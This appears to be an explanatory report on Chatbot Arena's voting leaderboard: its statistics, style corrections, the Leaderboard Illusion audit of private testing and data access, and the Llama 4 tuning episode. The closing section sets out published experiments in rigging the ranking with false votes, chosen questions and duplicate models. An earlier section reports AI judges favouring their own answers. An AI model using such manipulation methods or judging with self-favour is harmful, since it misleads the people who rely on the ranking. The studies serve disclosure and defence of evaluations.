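| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues took these agreement rates as evidence that the votes were of decent quality. But visitors and experts both favoured GPT-4 Turbo so often that they were bound to agree much of the time. If they had voted for it as often as they did, but in randomly chosen battles, they would still have agreed 67% to 75% of the time, excluding ties. In the battles against Llama 2 13B, visitors agreed with one expert no more often than they would have by chance.

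Single votes are therefore noisy, but visitors and experts picked the same overall winner, which is enough to put two models in order. The noise mainly makes the gaps between models look smaller. GPT-4 Turbo led Llama 2 13B by about 250 Elo points in the visitors' votes and by 330 to 370 in the experts'. The study did not test whether visitors and experts agree about models of nearly equal strength, such as those at the top of the ranking today. Chiang and colleagues also expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, and said their study covered helpfulness but not safety.

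### What wins votes

An answer may win a vote because it is more accurate, easier to read or friendlier. Visitors agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other, and Chiang and colleagues attributed this mostly to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested this weakness by giving annotators answers with deliberate flaws. The annotators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

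An answer's tone also affects votes. Arena had a language model label the tone of answers in its battles. Very positive answers, which were enthusiastic and highly encouraging, beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them. These are raw win rates, so part of the advantage may exist because models that give very positive answers are also better in other ways.

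The evidence on flattery is less direct. The language model that assigned the labels was told to ignore the visitor's side of the conversation, so the results can't show whether voters reward a chatbot for agreeing with a mistaken claim or praising poor work. Encouragement counted towards a very positive tone, so some flattery probably did too.

Votes that favour neither answer are also ambiguous. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question whether a tie means the two models are equally strong. It may only mean the question was easy. A vote for "both are bad" depends on the visitor's standards, which have risen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month.

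The rise was nearly as large after the researchers allowed for the language, topic and difficulty of the questions. It also appeared when they compared votes from the same internet address over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. People seem to have judged old models against the better ones they had since used, on the site or elsewhere. In 2024 the stronger model consistently won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner, so voters still preferred the same models but were satisfied with them less often.

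Harsher voters can still narrow the gaps between scores. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and the ranking counts all other votes as ties. If 64% of votes pick a winner, the stronger model leads by about 75 Elo points. If only 50% do, it leads by about 58, even though the models and the voters' preferences between them are the same.

### Adjusting the scores for style

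In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction for length and formatting. They added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula so that part of a win could count towards an answer's style instead of the model's strength. With length as the only extra term, the formula is

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ × z

z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of both lengths)

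Here s_A and s_B are the models' strengths and γ measures how much voters favour longer answers, all estimated from the votes. Dividing by the sum makes the length difference relative, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) give a z of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33.

Suppose model A writes 600 tokens about Lisbon and model B writes 200, so z is 0.5. If γ is also 0.5 and the models are equally strong, the log-odds are 0.25, and A wins 56% of such battles. The ordinary formula would give A a lead of 43 Elo points. Under the adjusted formula, A's extra wins count as an effect of length, and both models get the same score. The computer can separate length from strength because each model's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, γ goes up.

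The actual correction also accounted for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

The adjustment can remove some of a model's real strength along with the effect of style. A long answer to a maths problem may be long because it sets out the steps, which also make it more likely to be correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. A trial could, for example, show different visitors the same content at different lengths, which would separate the effect of length from that of content.

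The adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only the features that someone thought to count. When Arena added tone and emoji, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell. Meta had customised that version of Maverick to suit human preferences, according to a statement from the site's operators quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Even for length, one value of γ may not suit every task. In August 2025 Arena left the adjustment out of its main ranking of models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there.

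Arena used the same technique when it began turning ordinary chats into battles. In those battles, visitors favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its company had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. The formula now has a term for each bias. These biases are easier to correct than style, since an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality.

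### Harder questions and checked facts

Another way to get more information from votes is to count only those on difficult questions. In November 2025 the operators, then called LMArena, introduced a ranking based on the most specialised 5.5% of questions. They select questions for depth of reasoning and specificity. People who ask such questions probably know the field, but nobody checks their expertise.

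LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the expert ranking with the general one in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level on general questions, with scores of 1460 and 1465. On expert questions they scored 1545 and 1440, so Claude would be expected to win about 65% of battles between them. GPT-4o also did worse on expert questions, whereas models that reason at length before answering tended to do better. The expert ranking uses only 5.5% of the votes, so its confidence intervals are about four times as wide, but a gap of 105 points is too large to be chance. LMArena's example is a striking one, because Claude Opus 4.5 gained more on expert questions than any of the other 138 models in the comparison.

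Even experts rarely check every statement in an answer. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Software splits each answer into claims and keeps those that someone could verify on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger difference counts for more. An answer with no verifiable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false.

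The agents judged 87% of claims in text battles to be true, and the average answer contained five claims. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false one. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. The 87% figure also weights all claims equally, so a wrong medicine dose counts the same as a wrong film date.

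By default, votes make up 75% of the combined score and facts 25%. As facts counted for more, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Claude had gained from the style adjustment and the expert questions, so the corrections don't all move the ranking towards one true order. Across all models, the scores from votes and from facts were only weakly related.

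Arena expects that a model with poor factual accuracy will be practically unable to reach first place, but that depends on the model's lead among voters. The default weights are 75% for votes and 25% for the factual score. If one of two models wins 60% of the votes, it stays ahead unless its factual score falls below 20%, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. If it wins only 51%, a factual score below 47% puts it behind. Fact-checking therefore matters most near the top, where the votes are almost even. However, visitors see the combined ranking only if they select it, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

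### Scores from AI judges

A new model needs days to collect enough votes. Since the end of July 2026, Arena has published provisional scores from a reward model, a program that rates how much people would probably like an answer. The company trained it on millions of votes. To score a new model, Arena has it answer real questions from past battles, and the reward model compares these answers with those of other models. The provisional score is ready in under an hour and stays in the ranking until there are enough human votes to replace it.

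In a test, the company trained a reward model on data up to April 2026 and applied it to models released later. Its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. For pairs of models more than 10 points apart, it agreed with the votes on which was better over 90% of the time, and beyond 15 points it always agreed. So these scores mainly affect when a model enters the ranking and have little effect on the final order. However, a high correlation is easier to get when the models differ widely in strength, and several of the leaders are within 10 points of each other. The reward model also learned from people who like long and cheerful answers, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence of quality.

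Developers can use a reward model to train models as well as rank them. Arena reported in October 2026 that training on 5 million of its votes, combined with explicit scoring criteria, had raised an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, to second place in Arena's live ranking. Pleasing the viewer is nearly the whole purpose of a picture, but in a chatbot the same method could also reinforce habits that win votes without making the answers more accurate.

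Many other tests use ordinary language models as judges. In September 2026 the company found that such judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose those answers. This did not affect the main ranking, which comes from people's votes, but a ranking that relied on one of these judges would give the judge's own model an unfair advantage. The fact-checking agents could have a similar bias if they run on one of the ranked models.

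Only part of this is favouritism. A judge that gets a question wrong may prefer any answer with the same mistake, whether its own or a rival's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* corrects for this by comparing how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference held up. Both favouritism and lack of knowledge would distort the ranking, but a more capable judge would fix only the errors that come from lack of knowledge.

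### Can users still tell the strongest models apart?

In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking, ahead of two other Gemini 4 models, Argon and Neon. The figures come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The table compares this ranking with those from two earlier weeks and with the front-end coding ranking, in which visitors compare working web pages.

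| Ranking and week in 2026 | First | Second | Third | Gap from first to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 27 July to 2 August | 1509 | 1505 | 1502 | 7 |
| Text, 31 August to 6 September | 1507 | 1505 | 1504 | 3 |
| Text, 16 to 22 November | 1527 | 1520 | 1513 | 14 |
| Front-end coding, 31 August to 6 September | 1797 | 1762 | 1688 | 109 |

According to IT之家, the intervals for the top three text models in early September were ±5, ±4 and ±11 points, so their order was little better than a guess. The third, Claude Fable 5.1, had fewer than 3,000 votes. If two models are truly 3 points apart, the better one wins 50.4% of battles, and it would take more than 50,000 battles between them to be reasonably sure which is better.

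The leaders had spread out slightly by November, but first and tenth place were still only 26 points apart. At that gap, the top model should win about 54% of battles against the tenth, an edge no single user would notice. Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503 points, the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which had been in the ranking since February.

Models have kept improving despite this crowding. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into an index, and the leading score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. The index and Arena's ratings use scales that aren't comparable, but the contrast suggests that general chat has become a poor way to see the progress. Arena says that obvious failures have become rarer and differences in quality more subtle.

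Individual models also rank very differently on other measures. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it was third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, and first in Arena's web development ranking, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*. IT之家 reported that it was only 13th in the text ranking at the start of August. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led front-end coding in early September and joined the text ranking a few days later, but no OpenAI model was in the top eight for text in mid-November. IT之家 listed five Claude models, two Gemini models and Meta's Muse Wonder in those places.

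Users can still tell strong models apart when the task is difficult and they can see whether the result works. In the September front-end coding ranking, the first model was expected to beat the third in 65% of battles. Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 1762 points. The tenth model had 1625, and Claude Opus 4.6 was not in the top ten. In the text ranking, the two Claude models were one point apart. Part of the contrast may come from the users, since people who build web pages probably know better what they want. But errors are also easier to notice on a web page, where users can click a button and see that it doesn't work, than in a chat answer, where a false sentence looks much like a true one.

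## Audits of private testing, data access and funding

The top models in Chatbot Arena's text ranking have such close scores that a small advantage can decide which developer can claim the best model. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 audit by Shivalika Singh, Sara Hooker and colleagues, accused the site of giving such advantages to a few large companies. The site's operators, then called LMArena, disputed several figures and defended most of the practices.

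The audit grew out of a complaint by several of its researchers who worked at Cohere. The AI developer had entered a model called Aya Expanse in October 2024 and thought the site was showing it to too few visitors. When the researchers asked the operators about this, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants of a model. Researchers from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions also took part in the audit, but Cohere had an interest in the result because it competes in the ranking. Cohere also had records that a neutral outsider would have lacked, including the questions visitors had put to its models.

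### Private variants

The auditors' records covered about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Most of the battles came from data the operators had published, and 43,729 came from data they had shared with Cohere. Old versions of the ranking showed how many battles included each public model between January 2024 and April 2025. None of this revealed private tests, because the operators remove them from the data they release.

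From January to March 2025, the auditors therefore ran 5,864 battles on the site, about 150 a day. They used software to prompt the models for their names and developers. Replies from a variant codenamed "kronus", for example, identified it as Llama, trained by Meta. Because the site discards votes from such battles, the study did not affect the ranking.

In this way the auditors found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 in the separate ranking for questions about images. The auditors found none from a university laboratory.

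A model's self-identification is weak evidence, though. Some of the anonymous entries that identified themselves as ChatGPT were LMArena's own experiments, and seven of Meta's 27 variants were identified from only one to four answers each. The count could be off by a few, but the operators did not dispute it in their reply. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, from April 2025, reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models, so private testing was routine by then.

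The auditors called this an undisclosed policy. Arena pointed out in its reply that the rules had been public since March 2024, and the version that LMSYS (2024) published that May does describe such private tests. Close followers of the site also knew about them. Willison wrote in April 2024 about a "gpt2-chatbot" there, which turned out to belong to OpenAI. But the rules described testing one model at a time and did not mention that a developer could enter 27 variants and publish the score of one. The operators agreed to state this explicitly, and did so later in 2025.

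They also denied favouring large companies. They said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The comparison is weak evidence of equal treatment, because Cohere had tested nothing privately before the audit and entered at least some of those models to study the effect of private testing. Equal access also helps only developers who know about it and have many variants to test.

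### The best of many scores

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, each scored with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes the highest score. How much too high will that score be, on average?

The error in a single score has about a 93.3% chance of being below +15 points. The chance that all ten errors are below +15 is 0.933^10, or 50%. So half the time the best score is more than 15 points too high. In general, if F(x) is the chance that one error is below x, the chance that the largest of N errors is below x is F(x)^N. Averaging over that distribution gives

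expected excess = c × standard error

where c depends only on the number of variants. For ten variants c is 1.54, so the published score is 15.4 points too high on average. The last column of the table uses a standard error of 6.3 points, which is what *The Leaderboard Illusion* calculates for a model with 3,000 votes.

| Equal variants tested | c | Excess with a standard error of 10 | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
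|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

In practice the variants differ in strength, so part of the gain is real. Suppose the true strengths of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4, and the highest should be 1.54 × 22.4, or 34 points, above the average variant. True differences account for 20²/(20² + 10²), or 80%, of the variance in the scores and the same share of the lead, so about 27 of the 34 points are a real advantage with voters and 7 are luck.

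Much of the dispute over the numbers comes from confusing these two things. The operators objected to an early version of the audit's simulation, in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. In the revised audit, the gain is about 50 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, the operators argue that the result depends almost entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. They are right, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they do differ.

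The auditors and the operators give similar estimates of how many points luck alone can add. For 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, the auditors calculate an excess of 17.7 points, using an approximation that runs high (the exact figure is 14.3, as in the table). The operators' simulation, based on real votes, gave about 11. The leaders are now so close together that even 11 points can make a difference of several places.

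The operators see the real part of the gain as a service, because they think a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a good answer for a visitor who wants to know which available model people prefer, because the number of rejected variants doesn't matter for that purpose. It is a worse answer for anyone who uses the ranking to compare developers. A company whose models are slightly weaker on average can finish ahead of a rival that submitted only one, because voters helped it choose from 27. The chosen variant is also the one that best suits the voters' taste in length and tone.

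### Do fresh votes correct the error?

Votes cast after the choice are not affected by it, so the luck gradually washes out. If the site pools old and new votes, the share of the original excess that remains is roughly

old votes / (old votes + new votes)

A model chosen for having the highest score among 27 equally strong variants, each with 3,000 votes, starts about 12.7 points too high. The excess falls to about 6 points after another 3,000 votes and to about 1 after 27,000. If the site counted only the new votes, the excess would disappear at once, though the score would be less precise at first.

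In reply to the audit, the operators promised to mark a score as provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. If a model already had 3,000 votes from before release, 2,000 new ones would still leave 60% of the excess in its score. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apply a "preliminary" label to every model tested before release. But they do not specify how many fresh votes it takes to remove the label or whether the old votes then stop counting. A label also does little to limit the publicity an inflated score receives, because companies announce their scores on launch day, when the excess is largest.

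New votes do not change the real part of the gain. If a developer picked the variant with the most appealing style, new voters will like that style too.

### An experiment with identical models

The auditors had no access to the scores of other companies' private variants, so in March 2025 they submitted some of their own. They entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B without telling the operators that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The auditors also entered two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

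The operators replied that the auditors had left out the confidence intervals for the identical copies, and that these intervals overlapped. The revised audit includes them, at about 21 points either way. They imply a standard error of about 15 points for the gap, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore ordinary noise, as the operators say, but the auditors' point was that a developer could benefit from such noise by publishing only the higher score, 1069. The 38-point gap between the two 32B versions is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference. With only two pairs, the experiment illustrates the selection effect but is far too small to measure its size across the ranking.

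### Llama 4

When Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that this version was "optimized for conversationality" and was not the one people could download.

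LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for style, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the ranking. A week after the launch, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

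LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta replied that it experiments with "all types of custom variants", and denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules. When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company, he told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

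Meta had tested its 27 variants for this launch. Luck in picking the best score can explain only a small part of the thirty-place difference, though people often tell the two stories as one. Luck would add about 13 points if the variants were equally good and had 3,000 votes each. In the auditors' experiment, a gap of 38 points spanned only nine models, so a difference of thirty places is almost certainly due to the tuning. Nobody has published the private scores, so it isn't known whether the experimental version scored highest of the 27.

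The experimental version's score appeared to describe a product that people could use. Willison told The Verge that this made the score "completely worthless to me". More votes would not have fixed the problem, because visitors did prefer the experimental version's answers. To prevent such mismatches, Arena now lists a model before its public launch only if the developer confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and it removes the model if they differ.

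A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing the model, by giving it standing instructions (a system prompt). In April 2026 Arena's rules still included a sentence allowing the developer of a public model to choose its system prompt for the arena. The company has since removed that sentence.

### Which models visitors see

How often the site shows a model affects how precise its score is and how much its developer learns. For each developer, the auditors calculated the largest share of a single day's sampled battles in which any one of its models appeared. This share was 34% each for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta, and about 3% each for Reka and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

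These figures exaggerate the contrast because they are the highest of many daily figures, each based on 100 to 200 battles. The auditors criticise the same kind of selection error in the ranking. The two highest rates also belonged to new models, a private Google variant and GPT-4.5 on the day after the date in its name. However, noise cannot explain the difference between 3% and 34%, and being new did not guarantee a high rate. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B, whose full name includes the date March 2025, appeared in only 5 of 151 battles on 19 March.

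The operators confirmed that they show the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way. But Chiang and colleagues had proposed choosing the pairs of models whose results were most uncertain, and the auditors saw no sign that the site was doing so. Arena states in its current rules that it reweights the votes so that uneven exposure does not bias the scores. Reweighting can correct that bias, but it cannot make a rarely shown model's score precise or change who receives the data.

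### Who receives the data

A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every question visitors put to that model. Developers whose models ran elsewhere could ask the operators for up to 20% of the votes involving their models. The audit estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for all 83 open-weight models combined, which anyone can download and run. Developers also receive more data when they enter extra variants of a model. Cohere's share of the questions, for example, rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

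The operators disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said the true share of open models was 40.9%. The gap is mostly a matter of definition. The auditors reserve "open source" for models with very permissive licences, which had 8.9% in the revised audit, and count models such as Llama separately as open-weight. Together the two groups had 38.6%, close to the operators' figure. Neither figure resolves the complaint about concentration, because Meta, whose models count as open, is one of the four companies that together received 62.8% of the data.

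The data is useful largely because visitors' questions recur. Among 197,217 single questions sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% repeated or closely resembled another from the same month. Visitors asked 7.3% of the December questions again, word for word, in January. The site's limit on common questions reduces the direct benefit of knowing them, but a developer can still learn from the rest what visitors tend to ask about and in which languages.

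### Training on arena data

To find out how much the data could help, the auditors trained three copies of a small Cohere model on roughly 166,000 examples each, varying only how many came from Chatbot Arena battles. They gave each copy 500 difficult questions from ArenaHard, a fixed test that the site's operators had compiled from visitors' questions. They used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

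| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. With 500 questions, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 percentage points, so the improvement is not due to chance. It equals about 200 Elo points.

The operators replied, correctly, that the audit contains no evidence of a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena, because it measured that gain on a fixed test with an AI judge. The 200 points should therefore not be read as a forecast for the live ranking. The auditors chose ArenaHard because its results had closely matched the live ranking, with a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation came from models that had not been tuned for the test, and it may not hold for a model that has been.

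The auditors' conclusion that the gain reflects overfitting is also less secure than the gain itself, because it rests on the flat MMLU scores. MMLU tests knowledge that a model mostly acquires before this stage of training, so a model could become much better at answering people without scoring higher on it. Human votes on conversations from another service would have been a better check. Still, the experiment makes it likely that arena data helps a developer please arena visitors. Under the 2024 rules, the operators gave a developer at most 20% of the votes from a private test, but the current rules mention no limit.

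### Models that disappear

In spring 2025 the operators listed 47 models as retired, but the auditors found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. The share of models that were retired or inactive was somewhat higher among open-source (89%) and open-weight (88%) models than among proprietary ones (80%).

Removing a model can distort the scores of those that remain if visitors' questions change afterwards. In one of the auditors' simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first type of task but only 20% of the time on the second. If D is removed before the questions shift from the first type to the second, B keeps its easy wins and never faces D on the tasks where D is stronger, so B's score ends up too high and D's too low. The questions on the real site have also shifted, with English falling from more than 80% of them in 2023 to little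 more than half by January 2025. Reweighting cannot correct this error, since there are no votes on how the retired model would handle the new questions. However, the auditors did not show how far the error had moved any real model's score.

The operators accepted this criticism more readily than the others. From 15 June, they recorded retired models in a public list under the 2025 revision of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

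### What the operators changed

The auditors made five demands, some of which the site has met in part.

| The auditors' demand | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Private results go only to the developer, who may withdraw a variant during the test |
| Set a public limit on variants, for example three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as capacity allows |
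| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such quota |
| Show the pairs whose results are most uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for users' experience and the ranking's integrity |
| Disclose which models the site has removed | Public list of retired models |

Arena has also set a low minimum, 20%, for the share of battles between two public models, so up to 80% may involve an unreleased one.

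LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. In its current rules, the company now promises only "a fraction" of the data, but still states that anyone can audit the ranking with what is public.

### The company and its customers

In 2024 LMSYS said Chatbot Arena was funded only by gifts of money and computing credits with "no strings attached". The project became a company in spring 2025, and that September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how their models perform with the site's users.

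Arena's business grew quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, reached $100 million in June 2026. Customers pay by use, so this revenue could fall faster than subscription revenue would. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The investment firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round.

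Arena therefore earns money from companies that it ranks. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as sources of Arena's money and calls the ranked companies its backers. Reports of the two funding rounds don't name any of the three as investors, so they presumably pay as customers. The investment research firm Sacra argues in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that this overlap creates a perceived conflict of interest even if the scoring is sound.

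The company replies that nobody can pay to enter or leave the public ranking, and that its business depends on people believing this. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* explains that the paid service uses the same voters and voting system as the public ranking, so suspicion of favouritism would make the service less valuable to customers.

This is a good reason to expect that Arena won't sell first place. Rivals pay for the service too, and each would object if another received a better score than its votes justified. It is a much weaker reason to expect Arena to avoid rules that suit all the large customers at once. Unlimited private variants, unpublished scores and generous access to conversations don't obviously favour OpenAI over Google, so neither has a reason to complain. Small developers and university laboratories, who pay little or nothing, lose out, as do readers who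 take the scores at face value.

These rules are older than the paid service, but money now gives the company a reason to keep them. The service also gives developers a new way to rise in the ranking without any improper votes. They can buy detailed feedback from the site's voters and use it to build a model those voters prefer.

### Independent checks

The audit, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, has since appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The abstract of that version no longer names Meta and refers to one provider that tested 27 variants before a public model took second place. Outside researchers, including Bakshi and colleagues, have also examined the ranking's statistics. Such studies test how well the published votes support the published scores, but they cannot show how many variants a company tried, how often visitors saw each one or what its developer received, because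 the public data does not include that information.

In February 2026 Arena announced a programme that funds independent research on AI evaluation. The programme may well produce useful work on methods, but researchers who depend on Arena for grants are not in the best position to audit its dealings with customers. The 2025 auditors had to identify private variants by prompting the models to identify themselves. Arena could make that unnecessary by publishing, after each release, the number of variants the developer had tested and their scores.

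## Experiments in manipulating vote-based rankings

Arena's rules allow private variants and paid feedback. A dishonest voter or developer could go further by casting false votes, asking only questions that suit one model, or entering models just to change the others' scores. Researchers have tried all three on copies of Chatbot Arena's vote records, not on the live ranking, so their results show what would happen if the site counted every false vote.

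### False votes for one model

A voter who wants to promote a model first has to recognise it from its answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by a team from Google and four universities, reports that this was fairly easy, because models tend to answer the same question in characteristic words. With well-chosen questions, a simple program that counted words could tell most models from the rest with about 95% accuracy.

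The team then used a record of about 1.7 million real votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the favoured model seems to be present.

| Favoured model | Change in rank | False votes | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, experimental | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

LLaMA 13B was easier to move in the ranking partly because it had only 2,443 real votes, compared with 47,703 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker has to ask so many questions because each of the 129 models appears in only about one battle in 65. The simulation also assumed a 5% error rate, so over 206,000 questions the attacker would mistake other models for the target about 10,000 times. The count of 3,127 votes presumably leaves out votes cast by mistake. Those votes would be spread across many models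 and barely affect the ranking, but they would make the attacker easier to notice.

The team told the site's operators about its findings in August 2024 and worked with them on defences before publishing. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for suspicious voters. The operators then began adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a service that tries to tell people from bots.

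### Why votes on other models help

An attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting in battles where it doesn't appear, because the Bradley-Terry calculation estimates all the strengths together. Suppose A has won 60 of 100 battles against C, B has won 65 of 100 against C, and A and B have never met. B leads A by 37 Elo points. If the attacker casts nine false votes for C against B, B has won 65 of 109, or 59.6%, and A takes the lead without any new votes in its own battles.

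Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested vote rigging on a record of 1.7 million votes. They added 20,000 false votes to promote models that started around 92nd place on average. Rigging only the favoured model's own battles raised it by about four places, while rigging every battle raised it by about ten. Rigging only battles between other models still raised it by five or six. The researchers emphasise that a few hundred votes can improve a model's rank, but the ten-place gain took an average of 2,000 votes per place.

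In these tests the attacker knew which models were answering. When the attacker did not know the models' names in half the battles, the gain fell to between four and six places. Adding as many as 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

Fleisig and colleagues gave their attacker a much larger share of the vote. They added up to 10,000 false votes to a set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. In one version, a program calculated which result of each battle would help the favoured model most. This lifted models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes.

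A less demanding version voted for the favoured model whenever it appeared and for the weaker model in every other battle. Its largest gain was only 15 places, but it brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the first version. Votes for weaker models pull down the other models near the top, which is probably why this version got more models into the top five.

These results also assume that the attacker can recognise the models. In a separate test, Fleisig and colleagues guessed correctly more than 80% of the time for most of the downloadable models, but only 40% to 50% of the time for three of OpenAI's proprietary models, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. However, their method for proprietary models was very simple, and the word-counting program did much better.

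### Choosing the questions

An attacker can raise a model's rank with honest votes by asking only questions that suit it, without having to recognise which model wrote each answer. Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place with Hungarian, and Phi-3 Medium from 46th to 32nd with Scots. Some models changed rank after as few as 500 added battles.

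These gains are probably overestimated. The researchers copied existing battles instead of collecting new ones, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. If a model had won most of its few Hungarian battles partly by luck, the copies repeated that luck thousands of times. New questions in Hungarian would give results closer to the model's real ability. In the researchers' own analysis, models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles, which supports this suspicion.

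Models still rose by up to 14 places when the researchers grouped questions by traits such as creativity or mathematics instead of by language. Those groups are presumably larger than the Hungarian or Scots ones, so luck should affect the results less.

### Adding models to the ranking

As the three-model example showed, adding copies of one model can change the order of the others without any false votes. The largest rise Fleisig and colleagues produced was from 19th to 4th place, with ten copies, and most models gained between one and seven places. Adding ten copies is also a large intervention. An average model in this dataset took part in about 3,600 battles, so ten copies add about 36,000, more than three times the number of false votes in the other experiments.

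Ordinary entries have a similar but milder effect. The researchers removed one model at a time, recalculated the ranking, and found that 42% of models had ranked at least one place higher because a single other model was present.

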